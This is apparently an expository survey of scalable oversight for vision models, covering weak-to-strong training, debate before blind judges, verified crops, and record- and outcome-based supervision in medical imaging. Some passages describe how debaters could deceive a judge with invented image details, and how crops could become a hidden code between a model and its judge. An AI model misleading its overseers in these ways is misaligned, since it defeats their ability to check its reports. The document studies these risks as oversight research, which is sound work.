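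Li and Cai show that this limit is fundamental, at least for linear students. Disagreement among supervisors doesn't reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai also construct two situations with identical unlabeled images and identical supervisor answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one situation and worse in the other. No procedure can distinguish the two situations without some correct labels. Choosing among supervisors may take fairly few correct labels, because the number needed depends on how many independent choices remain open, not on how complex the student's representation is.

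### When the supervisor goes by the background

A supervisor that can't see a bird clearly may judge whether it is a duck by whether there is water behind it. This works for most photographs, since ducks are usually on water, but fails for a duck in a field. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies what a stronger student learns from a supervisor that relies on cues like this.

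The answer depends on how common the unusual cases are. Let $\eta_\ell$ be their share in the labeled images from which the supervisor learned, $\eta_u$ their share in the images it labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ their share in the test. In the simplest case of the theory, the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of images. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

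$$\text{supervisor: } p+m(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2,\qquad \text{student: } 1+m(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2.$$

Here $p$ is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of backgrounds, and $m$ measures how sharply that representation separates usual from unusual cases. If $\eta_u=\eta_\ell$, the student's second term is zero and the student always beats its supervisor.

It can fail when the two shares differ. Suppose unusual cases make up 40% of the supervisor's training images, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The supervisor's error is $p+0.01m$ and the student's is $1+0.09m$. With $p=2$, the student does worse than its supervisor when $m$ exceeds 12.5, however many weak labels are added.

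Liu and colleagues then tested five pretrained vision models in various pairings on four sets of images, including birds on land or water, and cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, its students gained more as their own images became more balanced. But giving students more unusual cases reduced their gain when the supervisor had learned from data with few of them. This fits the theory, though it is surprising because balancing the data is a standard remedy for this kind of bias. A supervisor that judges by the background mislabels the unusual cases, so adding more of them gives the student more mistakes of the same kind to learn.

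Their remedy is to train the student a second time, using only the images on which it is most confident and a loss that penalizes it less for disagreeing with a wrong label. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of model pair, dataset and imbalance, by a relative 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. Part of this improvement arose because, when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, selecting confident cases removed many of the unusual ones. A developer who wants a model to report what its supervisor misses may want to keep those cases, since they are where the two are most likely to differ.

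### What the student already knows

The experiments with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, show how much can depend on the student's own knowledge. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, weaker image classifiers labeled pictures in six styles, from photographs to quick drawings, with 345 categories in each.

A linear classifier trained with CLIP on the supervisor's single best guess for each picture was less accurate than the supervisor in five of the six styles. Training it instead on the supervisor's probabilities for all the categories, which show where the supervisor was unsure, raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 61.1%. The paper's own method, class prototype learning, reached 64.7% and beat the supervisor in all six styles, though only by 0.3 points on photographs. With correct labels, the average would have been about 66.5%.

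Class prototype learning represents each category by a point in CLIP's internal space and assigns a picture to the nearest one. Each point starts where CLIP places the words "a photo of a" followed by the category's name, and the weak labels only adjust it. The student therefore starts with its own representation of a fox. In another test, on clip art, five supervisors ranged in accuracy from 51.3% to 69.5%, yet their students all finished between 71.8% and 72.5%. Since the quality of the supervisor made so little difference, most of the knowledge must have come from the student.

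In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a student acquires this kind of knowledge. They took 154 snapshots of one language model and 317 of another, saved at successive points in pretraining, and trained each to predict which of two replies people would prefer, using labels from a smaller model. The earliest snapshots failed to beat their supervisor. Later ones did, and then the improvement levelled off.

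The best predictor of success, ahead of the usual measure of pretraining progress, was how well a linear classifier could already read the correct answer from a snapshot's internal activity. The accompanying theory suggests why progress stops. The bound on the student's remaining error has one term for noise and another for the supervisor's consistent bias. Smaller training steps reduce the noise term but not the bias term.

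These were text models, but the same test would make sense for a vision model. Before training on weak labels, a developer could check whether the model already represents the relevant feature. But like PGR, this check requires examples with correct labels.

Weak labels may also help in a way that doesn't show in the student's answers. On a set of text tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. So a student can repeat some of its supervisor's mistakes while the correct answers become easier to find in its internal activity, and a developer with some correct labels could make use of that.

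### From categories to descriptions

These experiments show that a supervisor with poorer sight can sometimes bring out abilities in the model it trains that it lacks itself. They are weaker evidence about descriptions, because a classifier has to give one answer from a fixed list. AlexNet and its student chose among the same 1,000 categories, so the student couldn't say more or less than its supervisor. A model that describes a photograph also chooses what to mention, and it can avoid a labeler's objections by leaving things out.

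The outcome also depends on which part of the model training changes. In the ImageNet, CLIP and spurious-correlation experiments, training left the student's vision fixed and changed only a small layer or a set of category points. DPO changes the model that writes the answer, so it can teach that model to stop reporting a detail that its vision encoder still detects. This would fit the drop in coverage that Lee measured after RLAIF-V.

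The CLIP paper calls classification a starting point for work on vision-language models, and Burns and colleagues leave complicated generative tasks to future work. Jeon and colleagues come closer to such tasks, though with text. They had a language model with half a billion parameters label preference pairs, then used DPO to train a model with seven billion parameters on those labels. The small model had learned from comparisons about helpfulness, but the pairs it labeled were about harmlessness. With GPT-4o as the judge, the small model had a win rate of 59.8% and the large model 61.4%. RAVEN raised the large model's rate to 64.0%, and correct labels would have given 67.0%.

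So weak preference labels can improve free-form answers, even on an unfamiliar task. But both models in that experiment could read every word of the replies they were comparing. The small model may have judged the replies badly, but not because it couldn't see part of them.

A developer could test this directly and inexpensively on images by running RLAIF-V with a labeler that sees a blurred copy of each photograph while the student sees the sharp one. The test would use photographs for which people have listed both the plain objects and the fine details. If the worked example is right, the student would make fewer false claims about plain objects, but it would also mention fewer of the true fine details with each round, even though it could still see them.

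## Can a judge who cannot see the image supervise models that can?

A labeler with a blurred copy of a photograph can still compare a claim with that copy, but a judge with no copy faces an access gap and has to decide from what other models report. If one model reports a red traffic light and another reports a green one, the judge can question both models but cannot check the photograph.

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, measured how well such a judge does. Their debaters were four open vision-language models with about seven billion parameters each: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. The judge was a text-only model with 32 billion parameters. The questions came from MathVista, from MME (yes/no questions about pictures) and from MMMU (college-level questions that include images). A debate went like this:

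1. Two models answer the same question about an image. If they agree, there is no debate.
2. If they disagree, each describes the image in detail and argues for its own answer over two rounds. Both have the image and the other's earlier arguments.
3. The judge reads the question, the two descriptions and the arguments. It scores every premise for relevance, acceptability and credibility, drops those without full marks, and checks whether the rest fit the debater's own description.
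4. The judge picks an answer. On multiple-choice questions it may reject both.

For comparison, Adhikari and Lapata ran consultancy on the same questions, with each model arguing for the answer it had given. The table gives accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with one of the others:

| How the answer was reached | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo-D | Molmo-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
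| The model alone | 55.0% | 45.2% | 37.7% | 30.7% |
| Judge after consultancy | 59.9% | 55.3% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Judge after debate | 60.5% | 58.6% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

Molmo-O's large gain partly reflects how often it was wrong. When two models disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. If Molmo-O is right on 30% of such questions, a judge could score 70% by always siding against it. The judge didn't know which model was better, so it couldn't have used this rule. Still, a supervisor is most useful if it beats the better debater. Always siding with Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four models, would have been right on 55.0% of its disagreements. Debate was right on 60.5%, and consultancy did almost as well. When one debater was far better than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on MME, both protocols made the answers worse.

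Debate had a clearer advantage in limiting how often models won when they were wrong. Under consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right, while in debate, models won about as often as they were right.

Adhikari and Lapata then trained vision-language models on the judge's written reasoning from the debates and tested them on a benchmark not used in training. LLaVA 1.5 7B, which had not taken part in the debates, improved from 45.3% to 52.1% on average, and LLaVA-OneVision improved from 63.2% to 67.5%. Some of this improvement may be distillation, since the judge was a larger model with stronger reasoning. But training on the same judge's reasoning from consultancy lowered LLaVA 1.5's average to 43.4%, so the debates must have contributed something.

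### What the blind judge could not check

Adhikari and Lapata present this as weaker models supervising stronger ones, but the judge was weaker only in that it couldn't see the images. It had more than four times as many parameters as each debater, and many of the questions require mathematics or college-level knowledge, so it may often have corrected the debaters' reasoning rather than their reading of the picture. The main results don't include the judge's score when it had only the question, or only the two descriptions, so they don't show how much the arguments added.

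The debaters also argued for their own original answers. The debater that was wrong had usually misread the image or reasoned badly. A model trying to deceive the judge could instead choose the falsehood that was hardest to expose.

The judge's instructions state that debaters can use only premises they observe in the image, but no step in the procedure verified what the debaters reported. The instructions also tie credibility to detail. A debater that invented the lettering on a sign, and put the same lettering in its description, could get full marks. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with hallucinated descriptions can mislead the judge, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image.

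Another limit is that debates took place only where two models disagreed. The number of debates implies that an average pair disagreed on about 28% of the questions in MME, 50% in MathVista and 59% in MMMU. On the other questions, both models may have made the same mistake, and there was no debate in which the judge could catch it.

Blind people who use AI descriptions, like the judge, have to assess claims about images they cannot see. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind or low-vision people to pick out unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult images. On average, participants flagged 0.53 claims per image when they had a single description and 2.62 when they had a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed. False alarms made up 13 of the 118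 claims flagged with the summary, compared with 5 of 24 with a single description.

These participants heard no arguments, so they learned which claims to doubt from the disagreement alone. They could not always tell which version to believe.

### What verified quotations add

Debate has a better record when the judge can be sure that some of the evidence is genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks. In three of them, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not read, and a tool confirmed that each quotation appeared in it.

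On these three tasks, all but the weakest judge were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or with no help. But every judge did even better when it read the article itself. So if a supervisor has access to the image, it should probably look at it before asking models to argue about it.

On text tasks with no hidden article, debate gave little or no advantage over direct answering. GPT-3.5 gained a little as a judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse than when it answered alone.

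The study's one image task used questions from MMMU. The judge was again the same model as the debaters, and it also had the image. The difference between debate and direct answering was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but this is poor evidence about blind judges because the debaters had no information or ability that the judge lacked.

Adhikari and Lapata tested a different setup, where the judge lacked the evidence and nothing the debaters reported was verified. A verified quotation helps because the judge can read the words itself without having to trust a debater about what the article contains, although it still has to work out what the words imply.

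### What would count as a quotation from an image?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced debate as a method for AI safety in *AI safety via debate*, and argued that it works only if what the debaters reveal cannot be a lie. For example, two people cannot usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin.

In the experiment, a judge trained to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen bright pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Then one debater claimed the true digit and another a false one, and the two took turns revealing a total of six pixels. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images.

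Part of that increase came from asking the judge to choose between two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance and won if the judge gave any wrong answer. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare with 59.4%. Both debaters chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge, so their play was close to the best possible.

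The successful lies mostly involved eights and nines. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8. The debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one couldn't point to the dark place where an 8 would have a stroke. In photographs, too, it is harder to prove that something is absent than that it is present. If a model invents a dog, no single crop can prove that the rest of the picture doesn't contain one. It is easier to ask the model to show where the dog is.

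Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a person who couldn't see it. Each could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice claims that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue above and below the spot. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. A debater rarely needs to reveal a pixel, because the threat is enough to discourage lies about colours. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they left formal experiments to later work.

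For ordinary photographs, a debater could offer a crop, a marked point or a measurement. A program can confirm that a crop is an exact part of the original image. A marked point shows the judge where to look, and a measurement reduces part of the picture to a number, such as the width of a blood vessel.

A text-only judge can't use a crop or a marked point, since it can't see the crop and the point is just a pair of coordinates. It can use a measurement, but only if it trusts whoever took it. Crops are more useful to a judge who can see but can't inspect the whole image. Irving and colleagues give the example of a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, which is too large to show to a person but contains regions that a person could examine.

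### Can a weaker judge use crops?

The best evidence that crops help comes from Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*. They trained a model with four billion parameters to judge answers from much stronger ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The stronger model zooms in on parts of a photograph and returns the crops along with its reasoning and answer. The small model then estimates the probability that the answer is correct, that the crops show the right place, and that the answer fits them. It combines these estimates into one score:

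$$c=0.6\,c_{\text{correct}}+0.3\,c_{\text{place}}+0.1\,c_{\text{fit}}$$

If the score is too low, the system declines to answer. Rodriguez and Rohrbach measured coverage, the share of questions the system can answer while keeping its error rate below a set limit. They tested it on AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to trip up AI models. With a 10% error limit and a judge trained only to predict whether answers were correct, Gemini 3 Pro's coverage rose from 15.0% to 32.5% when its answers came with crops, although its accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

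Scoring the crops as well made little difference there but mattered more on V\* Bench, which tests small details in large photographs. On that benchmark, o3's coverage at a 5% limit was 23.1% with the full score and zero with the correctness estimate alone.

Here a weaker model usefully judged stronger ones on visual questions. However, the small model also received the whole image, so the crops showed it where to look but were not its only evidence. It had learned from answers that Rodriguez and Rohrbach already knew to be right or wrong, and nobody had trained o3 or Gemini to fool it. Coverage was also often low at strict limits. *SciEGQA* (2025) includes a stricter setup for pages of scientific documents, where one model marks the relevant regions and a second must answer from those crops alone.

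Training can also turn crops into a code between the model and the judge. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) gives an example with pictures of boats and islands that all contain both sea and sky. If a model always reveals a piece of sea for boats and a piece of sky for islands, a judge trained with it can learn to name the right category without seeing a boat or an island. The crops are genuine, but they aren't evidence of the category because either kind of picture could have supplied them. To counter this, the paper adds a second model that chooses pieces of the image to mislead the judge, who must learn to resist them. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) uses the same setup with concepts instead of pixels and lets the judge abstain.

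### Genuine evidence can still mislead

A crop of a birthday party might show a man with a knife and leave out the cake. The opposing debater could respond with a wider crop, which is an advantage of debate over a single adviser who chooses what to show.

*Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested something similar on scam videos. One debater argues that a video is a scam and another that it is harmless, and both cite its text and frames. A program checks the citations. A text quotation must match the source exactly, but a frame citation only has to name a frame that the debaters and judge received. A frame citation can therefore pass even if the debater misdescribes the frame.

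Wang and colleagues gave judges misleading arguments built from genuine evidence. An open model, GLM-4.1V, abandoned 57.6% of its correct verdicts after reading one such argument, but only 10.5% when it also read the other side. Training on debates reduced these figures to 4.4% and 0.2%. Stronger models needed the other side less. Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned less than 1% of its correct verdicts with or without it.

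The judges in this study had the frames and the text throughout, so they could check a misleading interpretation against the video. Wang and colleagues tested a judge trained on debates both with and without a debate about each new video. Its accuracy was 93.4% with the debate and 93.3% without, but with the debate it wrongly flagged fewer harmless videos that resembled scams (4.4% instead of 6.1%). As in the Google DeepMind study, debate added little to the accuracy of a judge that already had the evidence.

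### Measurements from an observer with no stake

A text-only judge needs someone to turn the disputed part of the image into words or numbers, and neither debater should do it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for medical images that could do this, although they used it to make models check their own answers.

The six models Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. Asking a model to solve the problem again without showing it its first answer rarely helped, because 79.0% of the new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Jin and colleagues therefore had the model compare its answer with a rival one and write a neutral question about a visible difference between them. A fresh copy of the model answered that question from the image without seeing either answer. They kept the original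 answer only if the copy's response supported it.

In a first test, the procedure overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that models had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. The final version lowered the rate of accepted errors by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also hid the proposed answer from the checker.

In a debate, a separate observer would look at the image and report to the judge on the point the two sides dispute. If one debater says a scan shows fluid on the left and the other says it's on the right, the observer only has to report which side looks different. Using a separate observer removes the incentive to misreport, but an observer that sees no better than the debaters may misread the scan in the same way as one of them.

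### Why did people gain more from debate than AI judges?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied text-only debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the judge chose between a true statement and a false one.

Among 92 human judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. The 80 judges in a separate consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which left plenty of room for correction. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but its final score is not far above what guessing would give. With samples this small, the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could be chance.

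The AI judges mostly started much higher. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a judge already gets most answers right, a debate has fewer mistakes to correct and can introduce more if it is confusing.

That doesn't explain everything, because results were still mixed when Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold true or false beliefs, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by ten points and GPT-4o by seven, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping, since some AI judges did improve. Instructing a model to hold a false belief is also an imperfect substitute for a real mistaken belief, because the model may stick to it simply because it was told to, whereas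 a person has no such reason to resist a good argument.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposed an answer and another criticized it. The paper found improvements for AI judges in three of five pairings of models. The tasks were programming problems and grid puzzles, with no photographs, and the judge had the whole problem and the proposed answer.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the three successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed after a debate. In the other two, the figure was at most 53%, and judges often just summarized what the critic said. A single critique gave almost all the benefit; further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

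These experiments differ in whether they used images and in what the judge could check:

| Experiment | Images? | What the judge had | Effect of debate on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | Yes | Six genuine pixels | Large gain |
| Adhikari and Lapata | Yes | Unverified descriptions and arguments | Small gain over the best debater |
| Kenton and colleagues, hidden articles | No | Verified quotations | Gain for all but the weakest judge |
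| Kenton and colleagues, MMMU | Yes | The whole image | No clear gain |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, video | Frames and text | Almost none for a trained judge |
| Carro and colleagues | No | Arguments and its own knowledge | Gain for people, mixed for AI |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | No photographs | The whole problem and answer | Gain in three of five pairings |

Debate tends to help when the debaters can tell the judge something it doesn't know and the judge can confirm it. A critic can do this even when the judge can see everything, by finding a mistake the judge overlooked. In code, for instance, the critic can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through that case. A judge who can't see a picture can't check claims about it in this way. No experiment in the table put people in the position of Adhikari and Lapata's judge, so we don't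 know whether people would do better.

### When pointing is enough

Suppose one model places a street scene in a particular country because of a half-hidden utility pole, and a second model disagrees. The judge has the photograph but hasn't noticed the pole. Once a debater marks the spot, the judge can see it, and if the opponent calls it a tree trunk, the judge can look again. Debate lets the judge check one small area instead of searching the whole picture, and it would do the same for a judge who received only that crop. The judge might still need a reference photograph of such poles, or another source it trusts, to decide whether such a pole indicates that country.

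The value of pointing depends on whether the judge can make out the feature once it knows where to look. Let $v$ be the probability that it can. Suppose that the honest debater always marks the right spot, and that a judge who sees nothing there guesses. The judge then picks the right side with probability

$$v+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-v)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+v).$$

If $v$ is 0.9, the judge is right 95% of the time. If $v$ is 0.1, the judge is right 55% of the time, and a more skilful debater can't help much by choosing a better crop. The judge could do worse than guessing if the dishonest debater is more persuasive.

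*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tests a method that lets a vision-language model look more closely at part of an image before deciding whether to answer. This helped with claims about whether an object was present or whether it was to the left or right of another. For claims about counting, colour and relative size, the models scored a true claim above a false one only 50% to 58% of the time, which is at or slightly above chance, and none of the closer looks tested helped.

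In a debate over the claim "This retina belongs to a woman", a debater could mark the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and a program could confirm that the crop came from the photograph. But an ophthalmologist who sees no difference there between women's and men's eyes still couldn't tell which debater was right. Debate might expose a contradiction, such as a debater treating a wide blood vessel as a sign of a man in one photograph and of a woman in another. It could also expose a false measurement if the judge had a reliable way to repeat it. But if both debaters gave consistent accounts based on accurate measurements, the judge still wouldn't know whether those measurements indicated a woman or a man.

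In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) consider a judge who can't tell good arguments from bad ones that are just as long and complex. They write that, in the worst case, such a judge could decide only debates in which one side has positively proved its case. Irving and colleagues would also have the judge reward a debater who successfully argues that the question can't be settled. For the retinal photograph, "can't be settled" may be the only verdict the judge can justify, even if one of the models has read the image correctly.

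## How can a reading be supervised when no expert can see the feature?

Ophthalmologists can't see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, and debate can't settle it for them, but they can check the patient's file. Researchers trained classifiers to predict sex from retinal photographs by pairing each photograph with the sex on record, so nobody had to judge the photographs. Hospitals keep many such records, which makes medical imaging a good place to study how far supervision can go when the supervisor can't see the feature.

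### Learning from records

Korot and colleagues developed their model on 173,819 photographs of 84,743 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The labels came from a central registry, though some participants had since updated their entries. On later photographs of other participants, the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.93. This means the model has a 93% chance of giving a randomly chosen woman's photograph a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man's, compared with 50% for guessing.

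When Delavari and colleagues asked ophthalmologists to choose between a man's eye and a woman's, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance. A model with an AUROC of 0.93 would be right on 93% of such pairs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different photographs, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Checking predictions against the records also showed where the model was weak. Its accuracy was 86.5% on the Biobank photographs and 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. At Moorfields, it was right in 85.4% of cases with a healthy fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, but in only 69.4% of cases with a diseased one. An ophthalmologist could not have noticed this from the photographs, because the wrong predictions would have looked no different from the right ones.

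Records can also be wrong, or measure something slightly different from what the model detects. For one Biobank photograph, the recorded sex differed from the person's genetic sex. The model's answer matched the genetic sex, so it counted as a mistake. This one match may be chance, but training on many such labels would penalize correct readings, much as training on labels from someone with poor sight would.

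A developer could use records to build preference pairs for training a vision-language model. The model would write several answers about each retina, and the developer would prefer the ones that better matched the records. This is RLAIF-V with a database in place of the labeler. It works only for claims about things somebody has recorded.

### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. Their three collections of chest X-rays contained about 680,000 images. Models trained on one collection and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. AUROCs were 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

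Gichoya and colleagues then looked for a simple explanation. If patients in one group tended to be heavier, for example, a model might only be estimating weight. They therefore tested how well such facts predict race without the image, and how well a model does with a damaged image:

| What the classifier received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
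| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest pixels clipped, to hide bone density | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

Models also did well when all their training images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so differences between scanners don't explain the result. In most cases one ninth of the X-ray was almost as informative as the whole. Models even did well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, though the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize these images as X-rays.

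A model trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing the data may have left too few images to learn from, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest. The tests rule out several single explanations, but Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of many small differences remains possible.

The evidence about what humans can do is weaker here than for the retina. Gichoya and colleagues didn't test whether radiologists could read race from X-rays, and relied on the profession's widely held belief that this is almost impossible. That belief could be wrong for ordinary X-rays, but it is hard to doubt for the filtered ones, since a radiologist is unlikely to read race from a picture that doesn't look like an X-ray.

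### Right answers for an unknown reason

After the first reports that AI could tell men's retinas from women's, some ophthalmologists suggested, half-seriously, that the models were picking up traces of mascara. A model that did this would do well when tested against patient records, and probably at a second hospital too, because women there also wear mascara. Checking its answers against the records would confirm that they were right, but not that the model was reading the retina.

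To test for a proxy, researchers need a guess about what it might be and cases where the proxy and the truth differ. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), which reports the mascara theory, also tests a biological one. Most women have two X chromosomes, one of which switches off at random in each cell, and this might leave a pattern in the light-sensitive cells of the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so cannot have the pattern. Dieck and colleagues ran their network on 36 photographs of such people's eyes, and it classified 33 as female, so they rejected the theory.

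It is harder to tell whether a model uses something it has evidently detected. Gichoya's team showed that race could be predicted from the internal features of networks trained only to find disease, and concluded that such networks might rely on race in their diagnoses. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) argues that this test is not enough to show such reliance. The last layer of a network gives each feature a weight and adds the results. The same features can predict race under one set of weights and disease under another, even if neither prediction affects the other.

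Glocker and colleagues also found that differences in error rates between racial groups partly disappeared once they corrected the test data for age and for how common each disease was, so part of the model's apparent bias came from the make-up of the test data. They recommend combining several kinds of test, but even then they describe finding the cause of such differences as an open problem.

Sometimes the record used to supervise a reading is itself a proxy. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an audit of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict spending, as a stand-in for illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. The algorithm predicted spending accurately,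 so checking it against more spending records would not have exposed the fault.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some facts aren't recorded yet when a model reads an image but become known later. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, used the usual standard for mammograms, which counts a woman as having cancer if a tissue sample proves it and as not having it if she remains free of cancer for 24 months. These outcomes can be used to check the model's reading even if no one agrees with it about what the mammogram shows.

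*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that also used outcomes as its measure. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

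Gommers and colleagues' main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was meant to show that AI support was not much worse. They had set the limit at a 20% higher rate, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

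AI-supported screening also found a larger share of the cancers (a sensitivity of 80.5%, compared with 73.8%). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (the specificity). According to Sánchez, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The gain in sensitivity needs care. Sánchez gives the numbers of cancers found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. These fit the usual formula:

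$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{found at screening}}{\text{found at screening}+\text{interval cancers}},\qquad \frac{6.4}{6.4+1.55}\approx 80.5\%$$

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, so most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening. Some of these extra cancers may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. A system that found only harmless extra cancers would raise sensitivity without helping anyone. The trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

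The trial also does not show superhuman perception, because radiologists made the decisions in both groups. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closer to comparing AI with human readers directly. Across 115,973 cases, an AI system detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, while the first human reader detected 7.54. The AI was also more sensitive than the readers' final joint decision. But it would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with the first reader's 5.5%, which may explain some of the additional cancers it found.

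Outcomes can correct a supervisor's mistakes, but they have limits:

- **They come late.** Gommers and colleagues enrolled their last participant in December 2022 and published in January 2026. A doctor who must decide today can use the model's past error rate, but can't wait two years to find out whether it is right about this patient.
- **Rare events need enormous samples.** The trial's rates imply about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance could easily produce. If the true rates were 1.55 and 1.76, a trial would need about 590,000 women per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. That is 11 times as many as the Swedish trial had.
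- **They can depend on what people already see.** The Danish researchers ran their AI on mammograms from 2014 to 2018, after doctors had decided whom to recall. If the AI alone had spotted a slow-growing cancer and it stayed hidden for two years, that correct reading would have counted as a false alarm. The Swedish trial partly avoided this because radiologists had the AI's help when deciding whom to recall.

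Despite these limits, outcomes can expose failures that doctors miss. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that, in a check of 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors received the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the pattern.

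### Can researchers make a hidden feature visible?

If people could learn to see the features a model uses, they could check its readings without waiting for an outcome. The retina is the best-studied example. Yamashita and colleagues measured about 40 properties of retinal photographs and found several that differed between men and women, including the angles of the main blood vessels and the colour around the optic disc. A statistical model combining these properties predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.78.

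That search started from what clinicians already knew how to measure, and it had a statistical weakness. With 40 tests at the 5% level, about two will look significant by chance even if no real difference exists. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, criticize Yamashita's team for not correcting for this. They took their hypotheses from a trained network instead:

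1. They trained networks to predict sex, using a set of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes.
2. They made heat maps of the areas that most influenced a network's answer. These highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea.
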